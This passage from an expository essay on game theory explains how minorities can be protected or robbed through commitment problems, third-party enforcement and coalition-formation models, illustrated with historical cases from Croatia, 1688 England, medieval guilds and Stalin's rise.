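Both groups prefer the third outcome to immediate war. But once the majority controls the state, the minority would get nothing from rebelling, so the majority can offer it almost nothing. The minority expects this and compares about 0 under the new state with 30 from fighting at once. It therefore fights, and the two groups together lose 20 that a binding promise would have saved.

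A majority can break its promises to a minority without malice. Its present leaders may intend to keep their word, but they cannot guarantee what their successors will do, or even what they themselves will do after a hard election. In Sri Lanka, Bandaranaike may well have meant to carry out his 1957 agreement with the Tamils, but he abandoned it within a year.

Fearon applied the argument to Croatia, where Serbs made up about 12 percent of the population. As Croatia moved towards independence from Yugoslavia in 1990 and 1991, its new nationalist government dismissed many Serb police officers, and Serbs in the Krajina region rebelled while the Yugoslav army could still help them. In 1995 a much stronger Croatian army recaptured most of the territory, and some 150,000 to 200,000 Serbs fled. The Serbs had been right to expect their position to weaken, but Serb forces had driven out many Croats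 during the rebellion, and the rebellion made the Serbs' own treatment harsher. Belgrade's promise of support also made war more attractive to them than it would have been to an isolated minority.

The same logic would have predicted more wars than occurred. Estonia and Latvia denied automatic citizenship to most of the Russian-speakers who had settled there under Soviet rule, yet these large minorities did not rebel. They could hope to do well in economies that were likely to grow, or they could leave for Russia. Lake and Rothchild themselves say that most ethnic groups pursue their interests peacefully most of the time.

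The speed of the change probably matters. Powell (2006) argues that the commitment problems Fearon describes share a basic mechanism that he traces to large, rapid shifts in power. If the minority's chance of winning fell by only 1 percentage point a year, it could threaten to fight next year almost as effectively as this year, and the majority would have to keep treating it well. In the example, the minority's chance falls from 40 to 10 percent before it can respond.

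### Guarantees that could prevent the fight

The majority could prevent the war by giving the minority more than 30 before power shifts, in a form that nobody can take back. The minority would then do better by accepting the new state than by fighting. This might work with money in a foreign bank, but much of what minorities want, such as schools in their own language or safety from the police, has to be provided year after year, and the majority can stop providing it at any time.

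The minority could also keep enough power to defend the bargain. If keeping its own police force gave it a 40 percent chance of winning a later war, the majority would have to keep offering it at least 30. Lake and Rothchild recommend power-sharing, regional autonomy and elections designed to make groups depend on each other's votes. Walsh adds that self-government prevents conflict only if people expect it to last, so guarantees against unilateral changes matter. If the majority can repeal an autonomy law by an ordinary vote, the law protects the minority no better than a promise would.

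*Credible Power Sharing Agreements* discusses Lebanon and South Africa, where power sharing had very different results. Lebanon's leaders agreed in 1943 to divide the highest offices among religious groups, and gave Christians six parliamentary seats for every five held by Muslims. The Muslim share of the population then grew while the formula stayed the same, and the dispute over the formula helped cause civil war in 1975. In South Africa, the white government negotiated while it still commanded the army. The interim constitution of 1993 gave every party with at least 5 percent of the seats a right to cabinet posts for up to five years, and protected property.

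Power-sharing in South Africa ended on schedule, but no general seizure of white property followed. From 2004 to 2009 the ruling African National Congress had the two-thirds majority in parliament needed to change the constitution's property clause, but left the clause in place. The temporary guarantees cannot explain that, because they had already ended. A more likely reason is that the government still needed investment and the taxes that white citizens and their firms paid. If so, the abstention condition explains why white property remained safe after the guarantees ended.

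An outsider can also make the promise believable by threatening to punish the majority if it breaks its word. In the example, breaking its word gains the majority about 40. If it thinks there is an even chance that the outsider will act, the penalty must exceed 80 to deter it. Barbara Walter, in *Committing to Peace* (2002), argues that civil war negotiations often fail for lack of such guarantees, even after the two sides have agreed on the main issues. But outsiders lose interest, and Lake and Rothchild warn that an intervention may be worse than none if the parties expect it to fade. After the First World War, Poland accepted a treaty under which the League of Nations guaranteed the rights of its minorities. In 1934 Poland announced that it would no longer cooperate with the League's supervision, and the League did not stop it.

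Separation would remove the need for a promise by giving the minority its own state. But *Partition as a Solution to Ethnic War* tested partition on past civil wars and found that it did not help prevent new ones. A new border often leaves some people in a state controlled by the other group, where they face the same problem.

Very small minorities are unlikely to start Fearon's war because they would expect to lose it, which also makes it hard for them to obtain guarantees. Wucherpfennig's *Executive Power Sharing in the Face of Civil War* models governments that decide whether to share power according to the threat of violence, and the 2 threaten nobody. They can, however, move some of their savings abroad before the majority takes control. Olson notes that capital often leaves dictatorships for stable democracies, even though it earns only modest returns there. If the 2 keep working at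 home, moving their savings reduces what the majority could seize but not what the 2 contribute each year. With *r* still at 8 and *W* down from 100 to 40, the majority would leave them alone once δ reached 0.80 instead of 0.92.

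## The 1990s: how other groups come to defend a minority

If the 98 rob the 2, the 2 can stop working or move their savings abroad, but each of the 98 loses very little as a result. Other people could impose a much larger penalty. In the 1990s, several economists and political scientists asked why anyone would accept the burden and risk of punishing those who harm somebody else, which is called third-party punishment. Most of their answers depend on what people expect one another to do.

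### A ruler and two groups

In *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, Weingast (1997) treated the defence of citizens' rights as a coordination problem. A ruler faces two groups, A and B, and can rob one, both or neither. Each group then decides whether to resist. The ruler falls if both resist but can survive if only one does.

Suppose each group earns 10 a year and the ruler demands 4 from group A (the figures are invented). Resisting costs a group 1. If both groups resist, the ruler gets nothing and loses an office worth 10 to him. Otherwise he keeps the 4.

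| | B resists | B stays out |
|---|---|---|
| A resists | A has 9, B has 9 | A has 5, B has 10 |
| A gives in | A has 6, B has 9 | A has 6, B has 10 |

B does better by staying out, whatever A does. A can foresee this, so it gives in, which leaves it with 6 instead of 5. Robbery is therefore an equilibrium, and the ruler only needs B to stay out. If he is worried that B might help A, he can give B 1 of the 4 he takes.

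Robbing both groups is riskier for the ruler. Each group would then have 9 if both resisted, 6 if both gave in, and 5 if it resisted alone. Joint resistance is now an equilibrium, but so is joint surrender, because neither group wants to resist alone, and so a ruler whom everyone hates can survive.

B may also have a reason to defend A if the game is repeated. Suppose each group resists every robbery, whoever the victim is, as long as the other group has always done the same. If B ever stays out, the alliance ends, and the ruler then robs B in a proportion *p* of later years. Staying out saves B 1 now and costs it 4*p* a year on average from next year. B therefore does at least as well by defending A if

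4*p*δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 1.

| Chance each year that the ruler robs B once the alliance ends | B's average yearly loss | Lowest δ at which B defends A |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4 | 0.20 |
| 25% | 1 | 0.50 |
| 1% | 0.04 | 0.96 |
| 0% | 0 | None |

If B is patient enough, the ruler leaves A alone because he would lose his office if he robbed it, and neither group ever has to resist. But there are other equilibria. In one, the ruler takes 4 from A every year and passes 1 of it to B, which then has 11 instead of 10 and doesn't want to change anything.

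Weingast argues that differences between citizens make the problem hard for them to solve on their own. A may want to rebel over a tax that B thinks is fair, and each group would prefer a rule that favours itself. A constitution can help by providing a focal point. If it forbids the king to raise money without Parliament's consent, both groups can see when he has done so, and each knows that the other can see it too. They don't have to agree on what a just tax would be. The king obeys because he expects to lose his office if he doesn't.

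Weingast applied the model to England's Glorious Revolution of 1688. In the early 1680s Charles II drove many of his opponents, the Whigs, out of local office with the support of the rival Tories. His brother James II, a Catholic, came to the throne in 1685 and turned on the Tories as well when they refused to support his plans for his fellow Catholics. Leading men from both parties then invited the Dutch prince William of Orange to invade, and James fled. The Bill of Rights of 1689 listed things a king could no longer do, such as raising money or keeping an army in peacetime without Parliament's consent.

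The Tories joined the resistance after the king had attacked them too, as B does when the ruler robs both groups. They were not defending the Whigs on principle. The settlement added a public list of offences, so that both parties would know when to resist next time.

### The people who carry out the order

A ruler who wants to rob a minority needs other people to do it for him, and they can refuse. In *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, Myerson (2008) considers a leader who is tempted to deny his supporters the rewards he promised them before he won power. If he cheats them one at a time, the rest may not find out. They are safer if they have a council where they can hear each other's complaints and desert him together. The leader also benefits from the council, because nobody would fight for him without believing his promises. But it protects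 only his supporters, and the minority may not be among them.

Dragu and Polborn extend the argument to administrators whom a government orders to violate people's rights. Suppose an official is ordered to seize the property of the 2. If he refuses, he loses a job worth 20, unless enough of his colleagues also refuse, in which case the order fails and nobody is fired. If he obeys, he suffers shame and a risk of later prosecution, which he considers as bad as losing 2. He refuses only if he thinks there is more than a 90 percent chance that enough others will too. A well-known law against such seizures can make officials think this more likely, even if they don't care about the law for its own sake. Dragu and Polborn conclude that publicising human rights laws can make governments more likely to comply with them.

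A ruler can fight back by changing what each official stands to gain or lose. If he adds a bonus of 5 for obedience, the official in the example obeys even when certain the order will fail. Bandeira (2024) examines when a constitution can restrain a powerful leader even though its enforcers can be bribed or threatened.

In *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, Hadfield and Weingast (2014) examine how legal order arises, including in places without a strong state. In their model, two buyers deal with a seller who may break his agreements. Each buyer can punish him by buying elsewhere, but the seller can withstand the loss of one customer. The buyers also have different ideas of what counts as a breach, so one may object to a late delivery that the other would excuse.

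An institution that publicly classifies conduct as wrongful or acceptable can solve both difficulties. When it classifies the late delivery as a breach, each buyer expects the other to boycott the seller and joins in. The institution relies on the buyers' cooperation and needs no police. Its rules therefore have to be clear, stable and well known, and they must prohibit enough of the wrongs that each buyer cares about. A buyer who found that the rules protected only the other buyer would stop taking part.

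This gives ordinary people a selfish reason to punish wrongs against others, and it gives lawmakers a reason to protect everyone whose help they need. Lawmakers have to include a minority that makes up a third of the customers, because a boycott without it might fail. But if the minority is only 2 customers out of 100, a boycott by the other 98 would succeed without them, so the institution doesn't need their cooperation and has less reason to protect them.

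### Why merchants needed a guild

Medieval merchants who traded abroad faced a similar problem. A foreign ruler could seize their goods or let his subjects rob them, and each merchant could only threaten to stay away in future. *Coordination, Commitment, and Enforcement* (Greif, Milgrom and Weingast, 1994) explains why this threat was too weak and how merchant guilds, associations of traders from the same town or region, made a stronger one.

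Suppose *n* merchants bring a ruler a net yearly revenue of 2*n* − *n*²/100, an invented formula in which each additional merchant adds less than the one before. With 100 merchants he earns 100. If he seizes a cargo worth 5 and its owner never returns, his revenue falls to 99.99. At a δ of 0.9, that loss of 0.01 a year is worth 0.09 today, so he takes the cargo. If all 100 merchants stayed away instead, he would lose 100 a year, which is worth 900 today, so he would leave the cargo alone.

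The lone merchant's threat is weak because trade is thriving. When the market is nearly full, one more merchant adds almost nothing, so the ruler loses little by robbing him. The 2 shopkeepers among 20 were in the same position.

A boycott also tempts merchants to break it. In normal times the hundredth merchant is worth 0.01 a year to the ruler, but the first one to return to an empty market is worth 1.99. The ruler can therefore offer that merchant a large tax cut and a strong guarantee of safety, and the merchant can believe the offer because his trade is now so valuable to the ruler. If enough merchants accept such offers, the boycott fails. Greif and colleagues argued that guilds had to be able to punish members who traded during a boycott.

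In 1284, German trading towns stopped shipping grain to Norway after Norwegians plundered one of their ships. Bremen refused to take part, and the other towns excluded it from their association. According to a German chronicler, the famine in Norway was so severe that the Norwegians had to make peace and pay compensation.

Economists disagree about how much internal discipline such a boycott required. Von der Fehr and Harbord argued in *Coordination, Compensation and the Expansion of Trade* (2011) that guilds did not need to punish members who broke embargoes, but did need the power to restrict membership. In the example, restricting membership would help because losing one of only 50 merchants would cost the ruler about 1 a year instead of 0.01.

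It would also leave some merchants outside. An older theory treats guilds as monopolies that kept competitors out to raise prices. A guild could easily have protected its members from rulers while harming everyone else. An outsider whose goods the ruler seized could not expect the guild to boycott on his behalf. A minority of 2 would gain a lot from joining a guild of 100, but the guild has little reason to admit them if they bring it more disputes than trade.

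### Enforcement among people who rarely meet

The merchants of a guild knew one another, but most people in a large society deal with strangers. If someone cheats a stranger, the two may never meet again, so the victim may have no chance to punish the cheat. The economist Michihiro Kandori studied this case in *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (1992). In his model, people meet in random pairs, play a prisoner's dilemma and then move on to new partners.

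Kandori found that members of a community can keep each other honest even if each person knows only what has happened to him. Each person cooperates until someone cheats him, and then he cheats everyone he meets. If one person in a community of 100 starts cheating, about 28 people are cheating after five rounds and about 93 after eight. Others eventually cheat the person who started it, and if he is patient enough, that prospect deters him from starting.

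Under this arrangement, one mistake can destroy cooperation in the whole community, and punishment falls mostly on people who did nothing wrong. The arrangement also works only if a victim prefers to respond by cheating others. He might instead keep cooperating to slow the spread of cheating, unless he would lose a lot by cooperating with another cheat.

A second result in the same paper is more encouraging. If each person carries a label showing whether he is in good standing, and his partner can see it, people can punish the cheat and spare everyone else without knowing anyone's whole history. If the labels are reliable and people are patient enough, this can work in a community of any size.

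Labels need someone to keep them up to date. Milgrom, North and Weingast (1990), in *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade*, showed how private judges could have done this at the Champagne fairs, where merchants from across Europe traded in the twelfth and thirteenth centuries. Before making a deal, a trader pays the judge a small fee to find out whether his partner has an unpaid judgment against him. If the partner then cheats him, a trader who has paid the fee may complain to the judge, who can order compensation but cannot force anyone to pay it. The judge records who hasn't paid, and later traders who check the record refuse to deal with anyone listed there.

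Suppose cheating gains a trader 10, the judge then orders him to pay 12, and refusing would cost him 50 in lost future business. He would rather pay the 12, which is more than he gained, so he has no reason to cheat. Traders also have a reason to keep paying the fee, because someone who skips it cannot complain and is therefore an easy victim. The system needs much less information than one in which everybody knows everybody's past.

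These arrangements help a minority only if the majority treats wrongs against the minority as offences. A judge who refuses to hear complaints from the 2 leaves their robbers in good standing. The contagion in Kandori's first result can also stop if people recognise the 2 on sight. When one of the 2 is robbed and responds by cheating someone, that person can refuse to deal with the 2 and still trust everyone else.

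### Two ways to keep the peace between groups

Fearon and Laitin (1996), in *Explaining Interethnic Cooperation*, applied the idea of random meetings to ethnic groups, whose relations they found to be peaceful far more often than violent. In their model, people meet members of both their own group and the other. They can find out how individuals in their own group have behaved, but they have trouble telling members of the other group apart. If someone from the other group cheats you, you know his group but not who he is.

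Fearon and Laitin describe two equilibria that can keep the peace. In the spiral equilibrium, one person's offence leads the victim's whole group to stop cooperating with the offender's whole group, and people behave well because they fear this. In the in-group policing equilibrium, the victim's group ignores the offence and keeps cooperating, because it correctly expects the offender's own group to find and punish him.

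The spiral only requires people to learn that an offence happened and which group the offender came from. In-group policing requires the offender's group to identify him, and the victim's group to trust that it will. But a misunderstanding can start a spiral by accident. If members of the two groups meet 500 times a year and one meeting in 1,000 goes wrong this way, the chance of at least one breakdown in a year is about 39 percent. Under in-group policing, the same misunderstanding harms the two people involved and perhaps one wrongly punished suspect, while everyone else goes on trading.

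The relative size of the groups also matters. Suppose the 98 and the 2 meet at random once a day, an honest meeting is worth 1 to each person, and cheating brings an extra 5. The table shows roughly how long a punishment has to last to cancel the cheat's gain, ignoring discounting.

| Offender | The other group shuns his whole group | His own group shuns him |
|---|---|---|
| One of the 98 | 248 days | 5 days |
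| One of the 2 | 5 days | 495 days |

A member of the 98 meets one of the 2 only about twice in 99 days, so he hardly notices if they shun him. The 2 therefore cannot protect themselves by threatening a spiral, and they depend on the other 97 to punish a member who wrongs them. But the 98 can easily keep the 2 in line by threatening to shun both for what either does. Real minorities often live and trade among themselves, which makes their policing of their own members more effective than it is in the table.

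Members of a majority may still want to police themselves. In the model, people punish an offender by cheating him, so they give up little by doing so. They may also worry that someone who robs outsiders with impunity will become dangerous to them. Collective liability can strengthen the motive. The anthropologist I. M. Lewis described Somali kin groups whose members jointly paid compensation when one of them killed an outsider, which gave them a financial interest in restraining their relatives.

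But in-group policing deals with individual offenders, and like Hobbes's sovereign, it fails when all 98 take part in the robbery. Fearon and Laitin's model is therefore better at explaining why a quarrel in a market doesn't usually become a massacre than why a majority refrains from expropriation.

### The problem of the redrawn line

All these forms of third-party punishment work only if outsiders see an attack on the minority as breaking a rule that covers them too. But the 98 can switch to the narrower rule that Hume's account left open, which protects only their own property, and keep enforcing it among themselves.

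In the game with A and B, such a switch can bring *p*, the chance that the ruler later robs B, close to zero even after B has abandoned A. B then has little selfish reason to defend A.

The English settlement of 1689 shows how this can happen. The Whigs and Tories had united against a Catholic king, and the Bill of Rights barred Catholics from the throne and allowed Protestants, but not Catholics, to keep arms. A few years later, Parliament introduced a land tax that charged Catholics, roughly 1 percent of the population, twice the normal rate. The double tax lasted for about a century without making Protestants feel that their own property was in danger, though it was much milder than confiscation and many Catholic families kept their estates.

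Decentralised enforcement can exclude a group just as sharply. In gold-rush California, miners wrote their own rules about who could work which ground and enforced them with little help from the state. Several mining districts barred Chinese people from holding claims. In 1854 the state's supreme court overturned a white man's conviction for murdering a Chinese miner, because it held that Chinese witnesses could not testify against white people. White Californians could still defend their claims against each other in court.

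Wallis and North (2013) point out that every society has some rules that treat people differently according to who they are or which group they belong to. They add that even rules that apply equally to all citizens leave out people who are not full citizens. Assadi's argument that AI systems would defend the property law they share with humans depends on those systems not excluding humans in this way.

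A majority can rob a minority more easily when its own members don't fear being next. If the 98 rob the 2 richest people, two others become the richest, so everyone near the top has good reason to worry. If the 98 choose their victims by religion or descent, people outside the targeted group can be fairly confident that they will stay outside it. The danger is therefore greatest for a minority that others can easily identify and that few of them could ever join.

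People's willingness to act against a minority depends partly on how they expect their peers to react. *Economics of intolerance and social conflict* (Gangopadhyay, 2009) models a member of the majority who is considering such an act and does not know whether his peers will approve. Approval raises his return by Δ, and disapproval lowers it by the same amount. If the chance of disapproval is λ, the act changes his return by Δ(1 − 2λ) on average, not counting its other disadvantages. If Δ is 4, he gains an average of 1.6 when the chance of disapproval is 30 percent and loses an average of 1.6 when it is 70 percent.

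In Gangopadhyay's model, approval becomes more rewarding as intolerance becomes more common. If people expect intolerance below a certain threshold, it fades away, but if they expect more, it grows until it settles at a high, stable level. He also assumes that the majority interprets the rules, so the same act can count as a crime in one society and a service to the community in another. The minority makes no decisions in the model, which is a serious simplification for large minorities, since they can organise and resist, but a minor one for small ones.

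The threshold can protect a minority because anyone who wants to make an exception of it has to change many people's expectations at about the same time. Suppose a ruler falls if 40 of the 98 refuse to obey him. To rob the 2, he has to persuade at least 59 of the 98 that the 2 are a special case, and each of the 59 must believe that the others are persuaded too. Private dislike of the 2 isn't enough, because a person who dislikes them may still expect his neighbours to condemn the robbery.

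A public law can create the missing expectation. When a legislature bars a named group from courts, offices or certain trades, everyone learns that the group's members no longer have the same protection, and that everyone else knows it. The law gives would-be robbers a focal point, as a constitution does for defenders. A minority may therefore have reason to fight even a minor exclusion that costs it little money.

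## Fear of being next: coalitions without a state

A law that singles out one group may reassure everyone outside it, but people who join an attack still have to worry that the strongest among them will turn on the rest once the victims are gone. In the 2000s, several economists studied societies with no state or court to prevent this, and asked when the fear of it would stop the first attack.

The central model comes from *Coalition Formation in Political Games* (Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, 2006), a working paper published in 2008 as *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies*. Each person or group has a fixed amount of power, such as a number of guns, and a coalition's power is the sum of its members' power. Someone proposes a coalition, and its members vote. If those in favour have more than half of all the power in the society, the coalition eliminates everyone outside it. The survivors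 can then do the same among themselves. When nobody wants to go further, those who remain divide a fixed prize in proportion to their power.

Elimination is permanent, so the victims cannot return with a better offer for some of the winners, as losers can when majorities cycle. The winners also cannot bind themselves to spare one another later. If a person with power 1 helps a person with power 10 to win, the weaker person cannot hold the stronger one to a promise of equal shares.

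### Self-enforcing coalitions

Acemoglu and his co-authors call a coalition self-enforcing if no smaller group inside it both holds more than half of its power and is self-enforcing. Because the definition refers to itself, we apply it to the smallest coalitions first. A coalition of one is self-enforcing. A coalition of two is not, unless its members have equal power, because the stronger can remove the weaker. A coalition of three members with different amounts of power is self-enforcing if none of them has more than half of the total, because the stronger member of any pair that removed the third would then remove the weaker.

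If a coalition is not self-enforcing, a smaller self-enforcing group with more than half of the power takes over. If several groups could do so, the one with the least total power wins, because any two majorities share at least one member, who gets a larger share of the prize in the group with less total power.

Suppose groups A, B and C have powers of 3, 4 and 5. If they keep the peace, they receive 3/12, 4/12 and 5/12 of the prize. B and C could remove A, and would then have 4/9 and 5/9 if they could trust each other. But C would then remove B and take everything. B foresees this and refuses to join the attack. A refuses to join either of the others for the same reason, so all three survive.

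The player with 3 is safe here, although it is the weakest and both of the others would like its share. It has no ally who cares about it and no court to appeal to. It survives because the player with 4 needs it as a counterweight to the player with 5.

### When weakness protects

If a group of power 10 joins the groups of power 3, 4 and 5, those three have a combined power of 12, which is enough to remove it, and they know they can live together afterwards. The new group would like to recruit two of them against the third, but it is stronger than any two of them combined. Any group that helped it would be its next victim, so none of them helps, and the strongest group loses everything.

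Suppose the newcomer has power 1 instead. Three trios are now self-enforcing and have more than half of the total power of 13: those with powers 1, 3 and 4; 1, 4 and 5; and 3, 4 and 5. The first trio has the least power, so it takes over and removes the member with power 5. The newcomer's share of the prize rises from 1/13 to 1/8.

This result depends on a tie, because the 4 is exactly as strong as the 1 and the 3 together. If the newcomer had a power of only 0.9, the 4 could overpower the newcomer and the 3 together once the 5 was gone, so the 3 would not join. The 3, 4 and 5 would remove the newcomer instead. With a power of 1.1, the newcomer would be safe again and the 5 would be removed. A small group can therefore be safe because it is just strong enough to restrain somebody else.

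Acemoglu and colleagues give another case in which the weakest group loses. Four groups have powers of 2, 4, 7 and 10. The group with 10 is too weak to dominate the groups with 4 and 7 together, so these three can coexist, and they remove the group with 2. *Power Consolidation* (Polborn and Polborn, 2025) describes a case in which a group of four survives intact. The table applies the same rule to these cases and to two in which one group has more than half the power.

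| Powers | Who remains | What decides the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 4, 5 | All three | Any pair would break up after removing the third |
| 3, 4, 5, 10 | 3, 4, 5 | The 10 is a danger to any two partners |
| 1, 3, 4, 5 | 1, 3, 4 | This is the self-enforcing majority with the least power |
| 2, 4, 7, 10 | 4, 7, 10 | The 4 and the 7 can restrain the 10 without the 2 |
| 3, 7, 11, 20 | All four | After removing the 20, the 11 could remove the 3 and the 7 |
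| 3, 4, 5, 13 | 13 | The 13 has more than half of all power |
| 1, 5 | 5 | The 5 has more than half of all power |

Being weak helps a group because its partners do not fear it. Acemoglu and his colleagues note that people may want to give up some of their guns so that others will accept them as allies. If the group with power 10 cut its power to 4.5, it would survive, because it would then join the groups with power 3 and 4 to remove the group with power 5. But it would have to destroy the guns, since nobody would trust an ally who could get them back.

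All such protection ends when one group has more than half of the power. In the table, the strongest group goes from being the victim to being the only survivor when its power rises from 10 to 13. At 13 it doesn't need a partner, so it no longer matters whom the others would trust.

Requiring a larger majority can make the weakest group less safe. Suppose three groups have powers of 3, 4 and 5, and removing any of them takes more than two-thirds of the power. If the weakest group were gone, the strongest would have 5/9 of the remaining power, which is enough to remove the other under simple majority rule but not under this one. The two stronger groups can therefore trust each other, and since together they have three-quarters of the total, they remove the weakest. In their argument for larger majorities, Buchanan and Tullock did not consider that such a rule also protects robbers from one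 another.

### A hundred near-equals

In the model by Acemoglu and colleagues, a coalition of people with nearly equal power is self-enforcing only if its size is one less than a power of two (1, 3, 7, 15, 31, 63 and so on). Four people are not safe together, for example, because any three of them form a majority and can trust one another. A group of seven is stable because three members are too few to take over, and any four, five or six who did so would then break up.

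In the community of 100, suppose 98 people consider robbing the other 2. The 98 would not be self-enforcing, because 63 of them could then throw out the remaining 35. Anyone who expects to be among those 35 therefore has a reason to refuse. But the model predicts that 63 people will act at once and throw out the other 37, since they have enough power to do so. The winning group is the one with the least total power, so the 37 strongest people lose.

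A community of 63 would be much safer. If 61 of them robbed the other 2, then 31 of the 61 could throw out the remaining 30. Fearing they would be next, those 30 would refuse to take part. The 2 would keep their property because the other 31 would be too few to rob anyone.

If one of the 63 people then dies, 31 of the remaining 62 lose everything, provided the 31 who attack them have slightly more than half of the power. Acemoglu and colleagues acknowledge that under majority rule, adding or removing a single member always makes a self-enforcing coalition unstable. Real communities do not swing between complete safety and mass robbery when somebody dies, so these numbers are not forecasts. But the reason for refusing to attack still applies. People won't join in robbing a minority that currently helps keep stronger people from robbing them.

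### Uncertain fights

In this model the stronger side always wins. Polborn and Polborn instead let the weaker side win sometimes. If the attackers have power *a* and the defenders have power *d*, the attackers win with probability *a*ᵅ/(*a*ᵅ + *d*ᵅ). The larger α is, the more reliably the stronger side wins.

The change matters a great deal to the 3. Suppose the 5 invites the 4 to help remove the 3. The 4 knows that the 5 will attack it afterwards, but it now has some chance of winning that fight.

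| | α = 2 | α = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the 4 and the 5 defeat the 3 | 90.0% | 96.4% |
| Chance that the 4 then defeats the 5 | 39.0% | 33.9% |
| The 4's chance of winning everything | 35.1% | 32.7% |
| The 4's share if it keeps the peace | 33.3% | 33.3% |

When α is 3, the 4 refuses to join the attack, and the 3 is safe from this alliance. When α is 2, the 4 joins even though it expects to be attacked next and would probably lose that fight. Fear of being next deters people only if they are sure enough that they would lose.

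In Polborn and Polborn's model, a player can also start a fight before finding partners. Suppose α is 4 and the 4 attacks the 5. The 3 would have preferred peace, which gave it 25 percent of the prize. If it stays out, it will have to face the winner, probably the 5, and has about a 15 percent chance of ending up with everything. If it joins the 4, its chance is about 19 percent, so it joins, which gives the 4 about a 60 percent chance of winning everything. An aggressor can thus force a neighbour into an alliance that the neighbour would have refused before the attack.

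Polborn and Polborn conclude that peace among three parties is rare and requires large differences in power between all three, as well as fights that are neither too predictable nor too random. But their players prefer a 35 percent chance of winning everything to a guaranteed third. Few people would take that gamble with their lives. Someone whose satisfaction rises with the square root of his winnings would want at least a 58 percent chance before giving up a secure third. The model therefore probably understates how far fear restrains ordinary people, though it may fit ambitious politicians better.

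Its main historical example is the Soviet leadership after Lenin's death in 1924. Stalin allied with Kamenev and Zinoviev to keep Trotsky from succeeding Lenin. He then turned on both allies with the help of Bukharin, Rykov and Tomsky, while Trotsky stood aside. After driving out Trotsky as well, he removed his three remaining allies from the leadership by 1930. All six men later died on Stalin's orders or by suicide.

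Stalin's allies may have gambled knowingly, as players do in the model, or they may have misjudged him. Polborn and Polborn remark that few observers in 1924 would have picked Stalin as the most powerful member of the leadership. Acemoglu's model assumes that everyone knows everyone else's power, and mistakes about power can undo the protection. If a player with power 3 wrongly thinks he is stronger than a player with power 4, both will expect to win the final fight, so they will join to remove the player with power 5.

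### When robbers gain power or rank

So far, we have assumed that a robbery leaves the robbers' power unchanged, but money can buy weapons and followers. In *Pillage and property* (2006), the economist James Jordan studied societies in which power depends partly on what people own, and any coalition can rob a less powerful one without cost or risk.

Suppose power equals wealth, and the three groups own 3, 4 and 5. The two poorer groups can now rob the richest and divide the proceeds so that each has 6. Neither can then rob the other, because they are equally strong, so the fear of being next that protected all three groups in Acemoglu's model is gone.

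Fear can still protect people when wealth is divided differently. Suppose one group has 6 and two others have 3 each. If the richest group robs one of the others, it will have 9, and the third group will be next. If the third group foresees this, it will defend the victim, and their combined power of 6 is enough to hold off the attack. Jordan calls a set of holdings supported by such expectations an endogenous balance of power, meaning one that arises from the players' own choices. It protects the two poorer groups, but it also preserves a distribution in which the rich group owns half of everything.

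*Stable sets in majority pillage games* (Jordan and Obadia, 2015) changes the source of power so that the larger group wins and wealth only breaks ties. The robbers need to outnumber only their victims, because people who neither gain nor lose stay out of the fight. In the community of 100, 3 people could therefore rob 2 while the other 95 did nothing. Jordan and Obadia also show that when the number of players is even and at least four, no stable set of outcomes treats all the players alike, so the model gives no symmetric prediction for the community of 100.

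These theories remain largely untested. In *Asymmetric majority pillage games*, Kerber, Rowat and Yoshihara (2023) allowed people to contribute different amounts of strength to a coalition because, they said, this would make empirical tests possible.

In Piccione and Razin's *Coalition formation under power relations* (2009), players seek a high rank in society instead of dividing loot. The losers fall in rank but stay in society, where they can form new coalitions.

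In a hypothetical group of seven people with nearly equal power, A is slightly the strongest and G the weakest. Members of a stronger coalition rank above members of a weaker one, and within a coalition the stronger person ranks higher. Because the seven are nearly equal, the larger coalition always wins.

| Coalitions | Ranking from top to bottom |
|---|---|
| A, C, E and G rule; B and F are together; D is alone | A, C, E, G, B, F, D |
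| C, E and G drop A | C, E, G, B, F, A, D |
| A joins B, D and F | A, B, D, F, C, E, G |

C, E and G could each rise one place by dropping A. But A would then join B, D and F, which would put C, E and G at the bottom, so they leave A alone. They fear their victim's return, whereas people in Acemoglu's model fear betrayal by their partners.

This kind of fear arises only if the victim can still act and has other outsiders to recruit. It protects A, the strongest person, but leaves D in last place. Piccione and Razin also find that if the ruling coalition loses its leader, the most powerful person, almost all its other members split into smaller coalitions and fall sharply in rank.

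### Binding agreements and patience

Much of this danger would disappear if people could make binding agreements. In *Does the grand coalition form?*, Heitzig (2026) asks whether they would then all join a single agreement. His example is countries that link their carbon markets. Nobody can rob or expel anyone, joining requires the consent of every member, and smaller agreements can later combine into larger ones.

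Heitzig proves that once everyone has signed, the agreement lasts, whatever the players' discount factor. Anyone who would later want to end it would not have signed, because they could already have broken up one of the smaller agreements beneath it.

Reaching such an agreement is harder. Players are certain to reach one if they are impatient enough or if there are only three of them. They are also certain to reach one, however patient they are, if the quarrel over shares is small compared with what each player gains from full cooperation. In other cases, they might go on forming and dissolving smaller agreements forever. Heitzig shows that this cannot happen on a fixed schedule, but leaves open whether it could happen at random.

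The difficulty arises because new partners divide only what their agreement adds to what they already had. Suppose two blocs could earn 100 a year together and will split any gain equally. If they earn 40 each beforehand, both end up with 50. If they earn 60 and 20, they end up with 70 and 30. The poorer bloc may therefore refuse to sign until it has a better starting point.

The more patient the blocs are, the less they lose by refusing an agreement. In both cases they lose 20 a year by staying apart. Averaged over the whole future, their combined loss from one period's delay is (1 − δ) × 20, which is 10 if δ is 0.5 but only 0.2 if δ is 0.99. Patience can therefore delay an agreement that would benefit everyone, whereas in the repeated games described earlier it helped to keep the peace because future losses mattered more. Heitzig finds that the sharing rule determines whether agreement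 is easy or hard for very patient players to reach, and he notes that automated negotiators, which can respond within seconds, would push δ close to 1.

Heitzig's result offers limited reassurance to a minority facing robbery because he rules out robbery from the start. It suggests that the 2 would be secure once they had joined a binding agreement with the 98. But the 98 would have to want to include them, and in the societies that Acemoglu and Jordan describe, nobody can make such an agreement binding.

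### Hunter-gatherers against would-be rulers

Hunter-gatherer bands give some idea of how people behave without a state. In *Hierarchy in the Forest* (1999), Christopher Boehm argued that these bands are fairly equal because ordinary members combine against anyone who tries to dominate them. He called the result a reverse dominance hierarchy. Members may still want power for themselves, but they would give up the chance of it to avoid the risk of being dominated.

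The anthropologist Richard Lee recorded an extreme case among the !Kung of the Kalahari. A man called /Twi had killed several people, and the community ambushed him. The men shot him with poisoned arrows, and after he died, both men and women stabbed the body with spears. Everyone shared responsibility, so his relatives had no single killer to take revenge on.

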